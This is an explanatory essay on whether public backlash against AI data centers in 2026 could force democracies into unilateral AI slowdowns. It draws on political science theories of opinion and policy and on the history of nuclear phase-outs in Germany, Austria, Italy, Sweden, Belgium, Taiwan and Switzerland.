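# Can public backlash force democracies into unilateral AI slowdowns, and what would the strategic effects be?

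## What counts as a backlash, a slowdown and a loss of leadership

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) became an election issue in the United States in 2026. Most of the anger was about data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI models. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper, attributes the reaction to strain on local power grids and water supplies. It counts opposition to large data centers among the most bipartisan issues of November's midterm elections and lists protests against AI in India, Britain and France.

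This opposition has prompted two predictions. The first is that it can force a democracy to slow its AI development. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) made an early version of this prediction in February, calling local opposition "the one thing that has the potential to slow the AI boom". The second is that a country that holds back will lose its position to a rival, which in practice means the United States losing its position to China. Both predictions depend on words that people use loosely. Commentators apply "slowdown" to anything from a county zoning fight to a halt in training the most powerful models.

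### Public anger and the points where it binds

Political scientists disagree about what a backlash is. Karen Alter and Michael Zürn define it narrowly, as resistance that aims to restore an earlier state of affairs, adopts extraordinary goals and tactics, and has entered mainstream debate. *Backlash*, a critique of their definition, objects that it hardly distinguishes backlash from other known kinds of resistance. The narrow definition also fits AI badly, since many opponents of a data center want better terms for their town rather than a return to a world without chatbots. A looser definition works better, in which public backlash is broad, organized public opposition that pressures officials to restrict a technology. The demonstrators who gathered in Imperial, California, in July 2026 to oppose data center expansion are a small part of such a backlash. By August, most states had at least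 one city or county that had moved to pause construction, as Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you*.

An opinion shock is a sudden, large shift in public attitudes, usually after an accident or scandal. The standard example followed the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, when many people in other countries turned against nuclear power within weeks. A backlash can also grow without such a shock. Neuman (2026), in *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics*, describes opposition that spread one community at a time and cut across party lines.

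Salience is how much an issue weighs in people's votes, regardless of which side they take. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) cites an Associated Press survey in which about three in four voters in November 2026 opposed a new data center in their community. Local ballot measures to ban or pause construction mostly passed. These results show which side voters took, but not how much the issue weighed in their other votes. A voter who cares more about taxes might support a local ban and then re-elect a governor who courts the industry. Data centers have low salience for her, even though she has a clear view on them.

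Pressure also depends on veto points, which are places in a political system where someone can block a decision, such as a court, an upper chamber or a local permit office. In Texas a developer may need permits from the state's environmental commission, so the commission is a veto point for the whole state. Legislatures can also remove veto points. A 2025 West Virginia law, as Kump explains, exempts certified data centers from county and municipal rules on everything from zoning to noise.

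A local veto point usually produces a moratorium, a temporary official halt to an activity. *Bans and Moratoriums*, a policy guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, includes the example of Groton, Connecticut, which paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that commissioners in Hill County, Texas, adopted a pause of up to a year, faced a developer's suit for $100 million in damages, and replaced the pause with a checklist for developers two weeks after passing it. Durability is whether a restriction survives after the opinion shock that produced it has faded, and Hill County's pause was repealed while the public was still angry.

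### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, and the work of building them. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. Elon Musk's xAI also builds on a very large scale. The United States leads China, whose best models are months behind.

The main physical input is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. A model acquires its abilities during training, and running the finished model is called inference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, estimates that training one frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). A cluster of a few GPUs can then run a copy of the model, but serving millions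 of customers takes many such clusters, so companies need large data centers for both training and inference.

Compute is relatively easy to control because it is bulky and comes from few places. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. The United States already limits the chips and equipment that China can buy, and the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the idea of compute as a choke point shaped those export controls.

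Better methods can partly substitute for chips, though. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a country with a frozen stock of chips would keep improving its models, but more slowly than it could with more chips.

### Four things a restriction can hit

Restrictions on AI differ first of all in their target, and the target largely settles whether they touch the frontier.

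**Where data centers are built.** This category includes Groton's ban and the pauses that Aton counted in 2026. These measures govern land, power, water and permits. They affect frontier AI only if developers end up with less compute or get it later.

**How models are trained.** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement that would cap the scale of training and limit dangerous research, while letting people keep using existing AI systems. Such a rule would apply directly to frontier development, wherever the servers are.

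**When models are released.** In 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model named Claude Mythos to the public, saying it was too dangerous (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*). Holding back a release costs a company revenue and denies outsiders access, but the company's own researchers can still use the model to build the next one.

A law might restrict how models are used, for example by limiting an employer's use of software to monitor staff or requiring consultation before a firm replaces workers with a model. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, includes such conditions among the ways parties may try to restrict technological change. These laws affect frontier development indirectly. If they cut sales far enough, developers have less money for training.

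### Why a restriction need not be a slowdown

Suppose a county bans data centers just as a company is about to build one there, and the company builds the same facility across the state line, with the same chips and on the same schedule. The county's residents may have everything they wanted, but the country has as much compute as it would have had without the ban. Leakage, the share of a restricted activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping, is 100 percent. If the new site opens nine months late, leakage is still 100 percent, but the country has lost time, so the delay matters as well as the share. If the company had moved the project abroad instead, the country would have less compute, while the company would have the same amount.

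Real cases come close to this. xAI met opposition over air pollution from its supercomputers in Memphis, Tennessee, and AI Now Institute describes the company as having moved a project across the state line in response. AP reported in January 2026 that xAI would spend $20 billion on a data center in Southaven, Mississippi, its third in the greater Memphis area. No ban had driven it out, and "moved" may overstate what happened: Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) placed the new building right beside an existing xAI site and called the purchase an expansion. The company's compute grew, to a planned total of almost 2 gigawatts. (The industry measures data centers by the electric power they draw; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

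Boulder City, Nevada, formally refused a data center. Its planning commission voted 6 to 1 in May 2026 against building it on city land, Kump reports. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the project on 88.5 acres of public land nearby. The developer then dropped its request to the city, as Sheehan (2026) also reports in *Boulder City Data Center Fight Shifts To Federal Land*. The project now faces a second veto point. An appeals board has found that the federal regulators likely broke environmental law, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026), so the move to federal land may still fail.

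Timing also weakens restrictions. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), an analysis for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned in areas with local restrictions faced delay. Most of the rest was already legally protected or would not need the affected approval until the pause had expired. Statewide measures are harder to avoid. Texas froze environmental permits for data centers in September 2026, and Barkin and colleagues expect the state to supply close to 30 percent of new US capacity in 2028. A long freeze there could therefore reduce the national total, unlike a county's ban.

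A slowdown is a fall in the pace of AI development itself. It is unilateral when one country's pace falls without a matching commitment from rivals. This would happen if Congress passed the national moratorium on data center construction that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, American training runs shrank as a result, and Beijing promised nothing in return. The "verified slowdown" in a plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July would not be unilateral, because the United States and China would both agree to it and each could check on the other.

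### Forced and chosen slowdowns

Voters force a slowdown when officials impose it because they fear voters and would not have imposed it otherwise. The Texas freeze is a plausible case of officials responding to that pressure, whether or not it ends up slowing AI. Kump reports that Governor Greg Abbott was calling the state the epicenter of AI development in late 2025, but by August 2026, in the middle of a re-election campaign, he was pausing approvals. However, Texas also tied the pause to an audit of its power grid and a review of water use, and nobody outside the governor's office can say how much each reason influenced the decision.

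Governments can also restrain AI on their own judgment. Barnett, for example, asks whether states that came to see frontier development as an unacceptable risk could still stop it. Companies can hold back by themselves too, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms made commitments on a broader slowdown, the subject of Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since outlined legislation to pace frontier development.

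The form a slowdown takes depends partly on who causes it. A government acting on its own judgment can target AI training, set a date, and make its restraint depend on what a rival does. Angry residents use whatever means they have, which for most of them is opposing a data center's building permit.

### Lead and leadership transfer

A lead is the time, in months, that a trailing country would need to reach the leading country's present capability. In an invented example, Chinese developers would need eight months to match today's best American model, so the American lead is eight months. If a restriction then cut the American pace by a quarter for one year, while China continued at the pace both countries had shared, the United States would lose three months of progress and its lead would shrink to five months. A cut of that size would have to last 32 months to erase the lead.

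Leadership transfer is the claim that if one country holds back on AI, a rival will take over its leading position, not just narrow the gap. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, makes a strong version of this claim, warning that humanity's technological future could fall to an oppressive regime if the United States fails to reassert its leadership in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first," a line that a Future of Life Institute essay quotes and disputes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI policy publication Transformer traces American worry about losing the lead to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming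 a world leader in AI by 2030, but doubts that the fear reflects China's actual priorities.

### The two arguments in premises

The forcing argument runs from opinion to the frontier in five premises.

1. Many people in the democracy oppose AI, or oppose the way companies are building it.
2. They care enough about it to affect what officials do.
3. Institutions give them a point where their pressure binds.
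4. The resulting restriction falls on something that frontier progress depends on.
5. The restriction lasts.

Therefore public backlash can force a democracy to slow its frontier AI development.

Polls are evidence about the first premise but not much about the other four. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60 percent of the public supported a call for a six-month pause in AI development, but no such pause followed. The paper cautions that public concern does not necessarily change policy. Because the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance. The premises are not really independent, since voters who care intensely are also more likely to defend a restriction later. Because the conclusion is only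 about what can happen, one country in which all five premises hold would establish it, but a prediction that backlash will usually slow AI would require them to hold together in most cases.

The transfer argument begins with a restriction already in place.

1. The restriction slows the country materially, by enough to change its lead.
2. Rivals do not slow down as well.
3. Rivals can use the opening, because they have the chips, power and skilled people to gain ground.
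4. The lead that narrows is leadership in something that matters.
5. No gain from the slowdown offsets the loss.

Therefore a country that slows down alone hands leadership to a rival and ends up worse off.

Barnett accepts a more cautious version of this when he writes that a state slowing by itself "risks falling behind rivals". He concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification, and he does not say how large the risk is. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, makes the usual argument for the fourth premise, which is that any great power will need independent, cutting-edge AI for economic and military reasons (NIPP, 2026). The fifth premise is as much a judgment about value as about fact. People who expect frontier AI to cause catastrophic accidents will count a few months of delay as a gain in itself, while those who expect it to bring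 mainly military advantage will not.

The two arguments connect at the first premise of the second. It is inconsistent to claim both that local bans merely push data centers into the next state and that those bans give China the lead. If a government or a group of companies chose to slow down, that would raise the question of whether leadership would transfer, even if voters hadn't forced the decision.

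## How public opinion turns into technology policy

Opposition to a technology becomes law only when someone with authority acts on it. Legislators, judges, county commissioners and voters in a referendum each respond to a different amount and kind of pressure. A small movement can therefore stop a local building permit even if it has too few supporters to worry a president.

### Five routes from opinion to law

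Elections affect policy through the votes that candidates expect to lose. A legislator who won her last race by four points could lose her seat if slightly more than 2 percent of voters switched to her opponent over data centers. A 70 percent majority that dislikes data centers but votes on taxes does not threaten her seat. Opponents of data centers therefore need voters who will switch over the issue more than they need a majority, and they need a rival candidate who takes their side. Under proportional representation, where a party's share of seats roughly matches its share of votes, a small party can also demand a restriction as a condition of joining a coalition. The German Greens entered the federal government in 1998 with 6.7 percent of the vote and negotiated a nuclear phase-out.

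A referendum separates one question from everything else voters care about, so broad but shallow opposition can win. Organizers need enough signatures, or a willing council, to put the question on the ballot. They then need a majority of those who turn out, often against an industry that can outspend them. About half of US states let citizens propose or challenge laws this way. The US has no national referendum, so referendums cannot produce a federal cap on AI training.

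Even without broad public support, one plaintiff can win in court if an agency or developer has broken a law and she has standing (an injury of her own that the court recognizes) and money for lawyers. Judges in American environmental cases often order an agency to redo its review, so a victory may only delay the project. Companies can sue too, as the developer in Hill County did.

Permit decisions for single projects take the least opposition to sway. A planning commission has a handful of members and usually a small audience, so a few dozen determined residents can be most of the public it sees. Seven commissioners decided the vote in Boulder City. The opposition has to be local and intense, and whatever it wins applies to one site.

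Officials sometimes act before anyone has organized. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term latent opinion for the judgments voters would form later if a policy went wrong. A regulator who expects anger over a future blackout may put conditions on a data center's grid connection even though few people have complained. The regulator has to believe that a backlash could happen and that voters would blame the agency for the blackout. The influence of latent opinion is hard to document because officials can nearly always give a technical reason for the same decision.

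The policy routes that require the least public opposition also have the narrowest effects. A few dozen residents can stop a data center from being built, but a limit on training frontier models would probably have to come from national politicians who feared losing an election.

### Open institutions and weak states

Similar movements have had very different results in different democracies. The standard explanation comes from Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt sorted the four countries by their institutions' openness to new demands and the state's capacity to carry out its decisions. Openness depends on such things as the number of parties and the legislature's independence from the executive. Capacity is higher where government is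 centralized, controls much of the relevant industry, and faces courts that seldom interfere.

Sweden was open and had high capacity, so opponents could get a hearing and the government could change its energy policy. France had high capacity but was closed, and its reactor program went ahead with few concessions. The United States was open but had low capacity. Opponents there won hearings, reviews and delays, but the result was closer to a stalemate than to a new policy. West Germany, which Kitschelt classed as closed with low capacity, also drifted into stalemate, with more confrontation at the construction sites.

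On this scheme, American opponents of AI should be able to obstruct its development easily but struggle to get a national decision to slow it. Enough separate delays could still slow frontier development even if no official decided to do so.

Four countries are too few to separate the effect of institutions from other causes. France, for example, also had little oil or gas of its own. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examined anti-nuclear movements in 18 wealthy democracies before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among elites, and whether the movement's goal was practical. Which of these mattered most depended on what the movement was asking for. Opponents of AI should therefore gain from disagreement among politicians and company leaders, whatever their country's institutions.

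### How a restriction lowers the demand for more

Success can weaken a backlash. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, modeled the public as a device that signals for more or less of a policy until the policy reaches the level it prefers:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R, the relative preference, is how much more policy people want than they have. R rises when people come to want more policy, and it falls when the government acts, even if nobody has changed their mind.

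Suppose a scale for data center policy runs from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (a complete ban), and a state adopts a moratorium. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Preferred policy (P*) | Actual policy (P) | Demand for more restriction (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the moratorium | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Moratorium in force | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Moratorium in force, public alarm has faded | 45 | 50 | −5 |
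| Moratorium expires, public still alarmed | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The moratorium cuts demand for restriction by three quarters, even though the public's view of data centers hasn't changed. If pollsters asked only whether the state should do more, the backlash would seem to have collapsed. The industry has as much reason to lobby for repeal as before, and it faces less resistance. Voters start to favor some loosening if their alarm also fades, but the old demand returns if the moratorium simply expires.

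Wlezien tested the model on US federal spending from 1977 to 1991, using surveys that asked whether the government spent too much or too little. Net support was the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". A 1 percent real increase in the defense budget lowered net support for more defense spending by 2.7 points. A 1 percent increase for social programs lowered net support by only 0.18 points, and people responded to social spending as a whole rather than to most of the individual programs. The model worked poorly for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, which Wlezien attributes to the public learning little about decisions in those areas.

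So a moratorium should reduce demand only if people notice it. A governor's statewide freeze makes headlines, but few voters could list the rules a dozen counties have passed. Wlezien also found that people reacted to the budget Congress approved, not the money agencies later spent. If AI policy works the same way, a well-publicized moratorium could satisfy much of the public even if every project moved across the state line. It would not satisfy the people who live beside the relocated projects.

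The thermostatic model may not fit AI at all. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) apply a version of it to issues on which voters take cues from the parties. They treat separately a smaller number of issues that divide people along lines unrelated to party, and a few that follow cultural shifts. Opposition to data centers has so far crossed party lines. If it is part of a cultural shift against AI, the level of restriction the public wants (P*) could keep rising faster than governments add restrictions.

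### Sudden attention and how it fades

An opinion shock usually begins with what Thomas Birkland, a scholar of disaster policy, calls a focusing event, which is sudden and fairly rare, harms or threatens a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Such events help groups that already have a proposal. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The spread of data centers is too gradual to count as a focusing event, but a deadly accident caused by an AI system would qualify. Such an accident would probably first help bills that are already written, such as the national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed.

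Attention then tends to decline. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident of a quick solution. People gradually realize what a solution would require, including the benefits that many of them would have to give up. Interest falls as they become discouraged, threatened or bored. Finally, the issue gets little attention for a long period, with occasional revivals.

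Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not exciting in itself. Noise and water use around data centers fit that description well, because they harm the neighbors while AI's users are spread across the country. Job losses might not fit. Downs said a typical problem of this sort hurt less than 15 percent of people, and if AI threatened the jobs of many more than that, they would have a personal reason to keep paying attention.

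In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy on most subjects is stable for long periods because a small circle of officials and firms controls it, helped by a favorable public image of what they do. Change comes when critics spread a worse image and take the issue to another venue, such as a court or a different committee of Congress. The new participants attract attention, which brings in more participants, and policy can shift a great deal in a few years. One of their main cases is American nuclear power, which a single commission and a single congressional committee had run for years before critics took the issue to courts, state governments and other committees.

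In Wlezien's thermostat model, one restriction reduces demand for the next, while in Baumgartner and Jones's account it can make the next one easier. The spread of local pauses to most states by August 2026 looks more like the pattern Baumgartner and Jones describe. But it is weak evidence against the thermostat model, because the residents of one county may be satisfied with their ban while people in the next county are only starting to ask for one.

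### What keeps a restriction in place

Some policies last regardless of public opinion because they change the politics around them. Paul Pierson developed this argument from the history of the welfare state. A pension program creates recipients who will organize to defend it. Workers also plan their lives around it, so abolishing it becomes more disruptive each year. Pierson calls this increasing returns.

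Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines whether reforms that took advantages away from organized interests lasted. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the reform survived. Airlines invested heavily in hub airports and new routes, and the carriers that entered the market wanted it to stay open. Congress also abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which could have restored the old controls. By contrast, the tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but left in place the committees that write them, and lobbyists recovered a good deal of what they had lost.

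By these standards a moratorium is fragile. It gives nobody a reason to invest, and the people it benefits never lived beside the data center it blocked. It abolishes nothing, and the board that passed it can lift it at the next meeting. A finished data center, by contrast, has owners, employees and a county government that relies on its taxes. A restriction would be more likely to last if it created a permanent agency or gave another industry a stake in keeping it.

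Downs expected agencies and programs created at the height of public concern to outlive it, and some evidence suggests that they do. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. In five policy areas, including defense and welfare, this activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. The federal government grew over the same half century, which may explain part of the increase. The count also includes abolitions, so it is better evidence that governments stay involved in an issue than that their original restrictions survive.

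### Whether opinion can beat a wealthy industry

All of these theories assume that public opinion affects policy. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro supported that assumption in 1983, when they found that American policy moved in the same direction as public opinion about two thirds of the time. Taken at face value, their result is encouraging for opponents of AI, since a big enough shift in opinion would usually change policy.

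Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), argued that the agreement between public opinion and policy is largely a coincidence. They checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes within four years of its appearance in a national survey between 1981 and 2002. They then estimated the separate influence of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th income percentile (their stand-in for the economic elite), and powerful interest groups. Each group's preferences predicted policy when considered alone, but when Gilens and Page put all three in the same model, the influence of middle-income people fell almost to zero and the other two stayed large. A proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. Its chance was 16 percent when interest groups were firmly against it and 47 percent when they were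 strongly in favor.

Critics reanalyzed the same data. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. The rich got their way on 53 percent of the 185 proposals where the two groups disagreed, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up roughly where it would if officials followed the middle class. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that such coincidence is too rare for middle-income Americans to be satisfied with the policies they get.

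The latest reply, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026), starts from Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at proposals where the support of rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns splits these into proposals that the rich liked more and proposals that the poor liked more. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to be adopted. But the proposals that the rich liked more passed more often and tended to have less support among the poor. Combining the two sets therefore hides the relationship and makes the poor seem to have no influence, an example of Simpson's paradox.

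According to Enns, a separate weakness of Gilens and Page's 2014 model is that its results depend on a correction for survey error, and nobody knows how large that correction should be. Support among middle-income and affluent people is so closely correlated (0.94, where 1 is a perfect match) that researchers cannot tell from the data which group officials follow. When Enns treats the public as one group, public opinion and business groups both predict policy, and their effects are not statistically different. This is good evidence against the claim that the average voter has no influence, but officials may still listen mainly to the affluent.

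If Gilens and Page are right, opposition to AI among ordinary voters will achieve little at the national level unless affluent people share it or powerful groups, such as unions, take it up. If Enns is right, both voters' opposition and the industry's lobbying matter. In either case, a national restriction would not be easy to pass, because even proposals that 80 percent of the public supported became policy only about 43 percent of the time. That figure is a simple count and does not depend on the disputed model. Gilens and Page attribute the low rate partly to institutions such as the separation of powers, which make any change hard.

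A federal cap on AI training would be a change in policy, so its supporters would face the usual difficulty of changing policy, possibly with some of the world's richest companies lobbying against them. By contrast, a developer seeking a building permit needs the government to act, so residents who oppose the project win if the government does nothing. Residents lose that advantage where a legislature has taken the decision away from local boards, as West Virginia's did in 2025.

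## Nuclear phase-outs after accidents and referendums

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of democracies giving up an advanced technology because much of the public opposed it. Between 1978 and 2017, voters or governments in Austria, Sweden, Italy, Belgium, Germany, Taiwan and Switzerland decided to ban it or phase it out. Belgium and Sweden have since dropped their phase-outs. France, Britain and the United States also had large anti-nuclear movements, but none adopted a national phase-out.

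### Germany

Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021) traces the policy to the 1970s, although foreign accounts often present it as a panicked response to the Fukushima accident of March 2011. In 1975, 28,000 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the southwest, and stopped its construction. About 200,000 people demonstrated in Hanover and Bonn in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The movement helped found the Green Party in 1980.

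The Greens proposed a phase-out in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, in 1984. According to Energy Transition's *German public became educated not fearful after Chernobyl* (2016), the Social Democrats (SPD) called for an energy supply without nuclear power in August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl explosion. The accident sped up a change that had already begun. A Bundestag paper from 1986 lists four SPD congresses, the first in 1977, at which the party had gradually worked out its energy policy.

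The SPD still had no way to pass a phase-out. Its candidate for chancellor, Johannes Rau, ruled out a coalition with the Greens, according to a May 1986 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. The governing Christian Democrats (CDU) and their allies won the January 1987 election. Chernobyl had changed a major party's position but not the law. Nobody built a new commercial reactor in Germany after 1989, but the existing ones kept running.

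The SPD and the Greens formed a government in 1998. The reactors' licences had no end date and strong legal protection, so the new government negotiated with the utilities. According to *Nuclear Power in Germany*, an industry account by the World Nuclear Association, the Greens threatened to curtail the licences without compensation if the talks failed. The two sides reached a deal in June 2000, and it became law in 2002. It banned new plants and capped each existing plant's total output at the equivalent of about 32 years of operation, so the last would close around 2022. Two small reactors closed in 2003 and 2005.

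Angela Merkel, who led the CDU, promised to undo the agreement. In 2006 she called it "absurd" to shut down safe plants that emit no carbon dioxide, according to the German broadcaster DW. After the 2009 election she formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP), and in 2010 they extended the operating lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and the other ten by fourteen. The extension amended the 2002 law but left the ban on new plants in place. Some 40,000 people protested in Berlin. *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) analyzes polls from 2009 and 2010 in which a majority wanted to keep the original phase-out, although up to 40 percent favored using nuclear power for longer.

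The extension had been in force for about three months when a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011. Merkel suspended it on March 14. The government then ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months; an eighth was already offline with technical problems. On March 27 the state of Baden-Württemberg, which the CDU had governed for 58 years, held an election. The Greens roughly doubled their vote to 24.2 percent and took the premiership in coalition with the SPD. A bitter dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart had also hurt the CDU, so nuclear power was not the only issue behind the result.

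Merkel's government had meanwhile asked two commissions for advice. The engineers on the Reactor Safety Commission reported that an accident like Fukushima's was virtually impossible in Germany. An ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and the government took that advice. The Bundestag's official roll call of June 30, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011), records 513 votes for the new law, 79 against and 8 abstentions. Most of the opponents belonged to the Left Party, according to *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*, a chronicle by the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). They objected mainly because they wanted a faster exit.

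The 2011 law closed eight reactors permanently and gave the other nine fixed closing dates, the last in 2022, which Dialogue Earth noted was also the end date of the earlier SPD–Green law. A motion before the Bundestag (2011) on the day of the vote described the withdrawal of the extension as a return to the "red-green" consensus of 2001. The immediate closures and the CDU's support were new. But Germany already had a statute, a timetable and two parties that had spent a decade defending them, so the parties did not have to invent a phase-out in the weeks after the accident.

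Fear of losing voters explains much of the CDU's reversal. Meyer and Schoen used surveys that placed people on a scale from −5 (shut every plant immediately) to +5 (build more). The national average fell from about −1 in mid-2010 to below −2 after Fukushima, and supporters of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, moved furthest. In May 2011, 72 percent of Germans doubted that the government's change of position was credible, but 60 percent of CDU/CSU supporters thought it was. Meyer and Schoen simulated an election in which the government had kept its old position, and concluded that the reversal won no new voters but kept the CDU/CSU from losing many of its own. Merkel therefore had a strong electoral motive, though she may also have changed her mind about the risk.

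Germany's utilities sued, but no ruling restarted a reactor. Judges found the 2011 shutdown order for the Biblis plant unlawful because officials had not given its owner a proper hearing. In 2016 the constitutional court upheld the phase-out but awarded the companies some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut off much of Germany's gas, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz kept the last three reactors running three and a half months past their deadline. They closed on April 15, 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 percent of respondents called the exit wrong and 34 percent right. The phase-out went ahead partly because the Greens were back in government and partly because the operators had spent years preparing for closure and had no new fuel on order. The CDU's Friedrich Merz, now chancellor, has called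 the closures a "serious strategic mistake", as the Bertelsmann Foundation reports, but Germany has no active plan to restart or replace the reactors.

### Six other phase-outs

Most of the other countries acted without an accident of their own, and some acted without any recent accident at all.

| Country | Decision | Vote | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum on opening a finished plant, 1978 | 50.5% against opening | Ban still in force |
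| Sweden | Referendum with three options, 1980 | 39.1%, 38.7% and 18.9% for different phase-outs | Target dropped; six of twelve reactors still run |
| Italy | Referendum on three nuclear laws, 1987 | 72–81% for repeal | All plants closed by 1990 |
| Italy | Referendum on a nuclear revival, 2011 | 94% against | Government has sought a law allowing new reactors since 2025 |
| Belgium | Act of parliament, 2003 | No referendum | Repealed in 2025; two of seven reactors still run |
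| Taiwan | Government pledge, 2016 | 59.5% voted in 2018 to drop the deadline | Last reactor closed in 2025; state utility has studied a restart |
| Switzerland | Referendum on an energy law, 2017 | 58.2% for a ban on new plants | Government proposed lifting the ban in 2025 |

Austria's vote took place before Three Mile Island. The Zwentendorf plant near Vienna was complete, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky expected to win. He hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote against it. Voters rejected the plant by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than three million, and parliament banned nuclear power the next month. Kreisky stayed in office. Attempts to reverse the ban continued until Chernobyl, then faded. Austria had no operating reactors, so it had no nuclear workforce or customers to campaign for repeal.

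In 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted in a referendum on the government's power to overrule local authorities on reactor sites, payments to towns that hosted plants, and the national utility's right to join nuclear projects abroad. No question asked whether to close the country's reactors, but politicians read the results as a rejection of nuclear power and shut all the plants. Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to revive the technology two decades later, but a second referendum was held three months after Fukushima. Turnout was almost 55 percent, enough to make the result binding.

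Every option on Sweden's ballot involved an eventual phase-out, and the options differed mainly in how fast the reactors would close and who would own them. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline. The government closed two reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005, but in 2010 parliament voted to let owners replace old reactors at existing sites. Owners shut four more between 2015 and 2020, mostly because electricity prices were low and a special tax on nuclear capacity was high.

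A coalition that included Green parties introduced Belgium's phase-out, much as in Germany. Later governments postponed closures, and after Russia invaded Ukraine they agreed to run the two newest reactors until 2035. Parliament repealed the 2003 phase-out law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

Swiss voters rejected a fast nuclear phase-out but accepted a slow one. In 2016, 54.2 percent voted against closing plants after 45 years of operation. Six months later, voters approved a law that banned new plants, which nobody was about to build, and let existing ones operate for as long as regulators considered them safe.

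Taiwan's anti-nuclear movement grew out of opposition to one-party rule. Lovering explains in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that the authoritarian Kuomintang government built the plants with little regard for local objections, and that the Democratic Progressive Party made opposition to the plants part of its identity. That party won the presidency in 2016 and closed the reactors as their licences expired. The government removed the 2025 phase-out deadline from the law after losing the 2018 referendum, but it did not extend the licences. In an August 2025 referendum, three months after the last closure, about 74 percent of those who voted supported restarting a plant, but the measure failed because they made up less than a quarter of all eligible voters.

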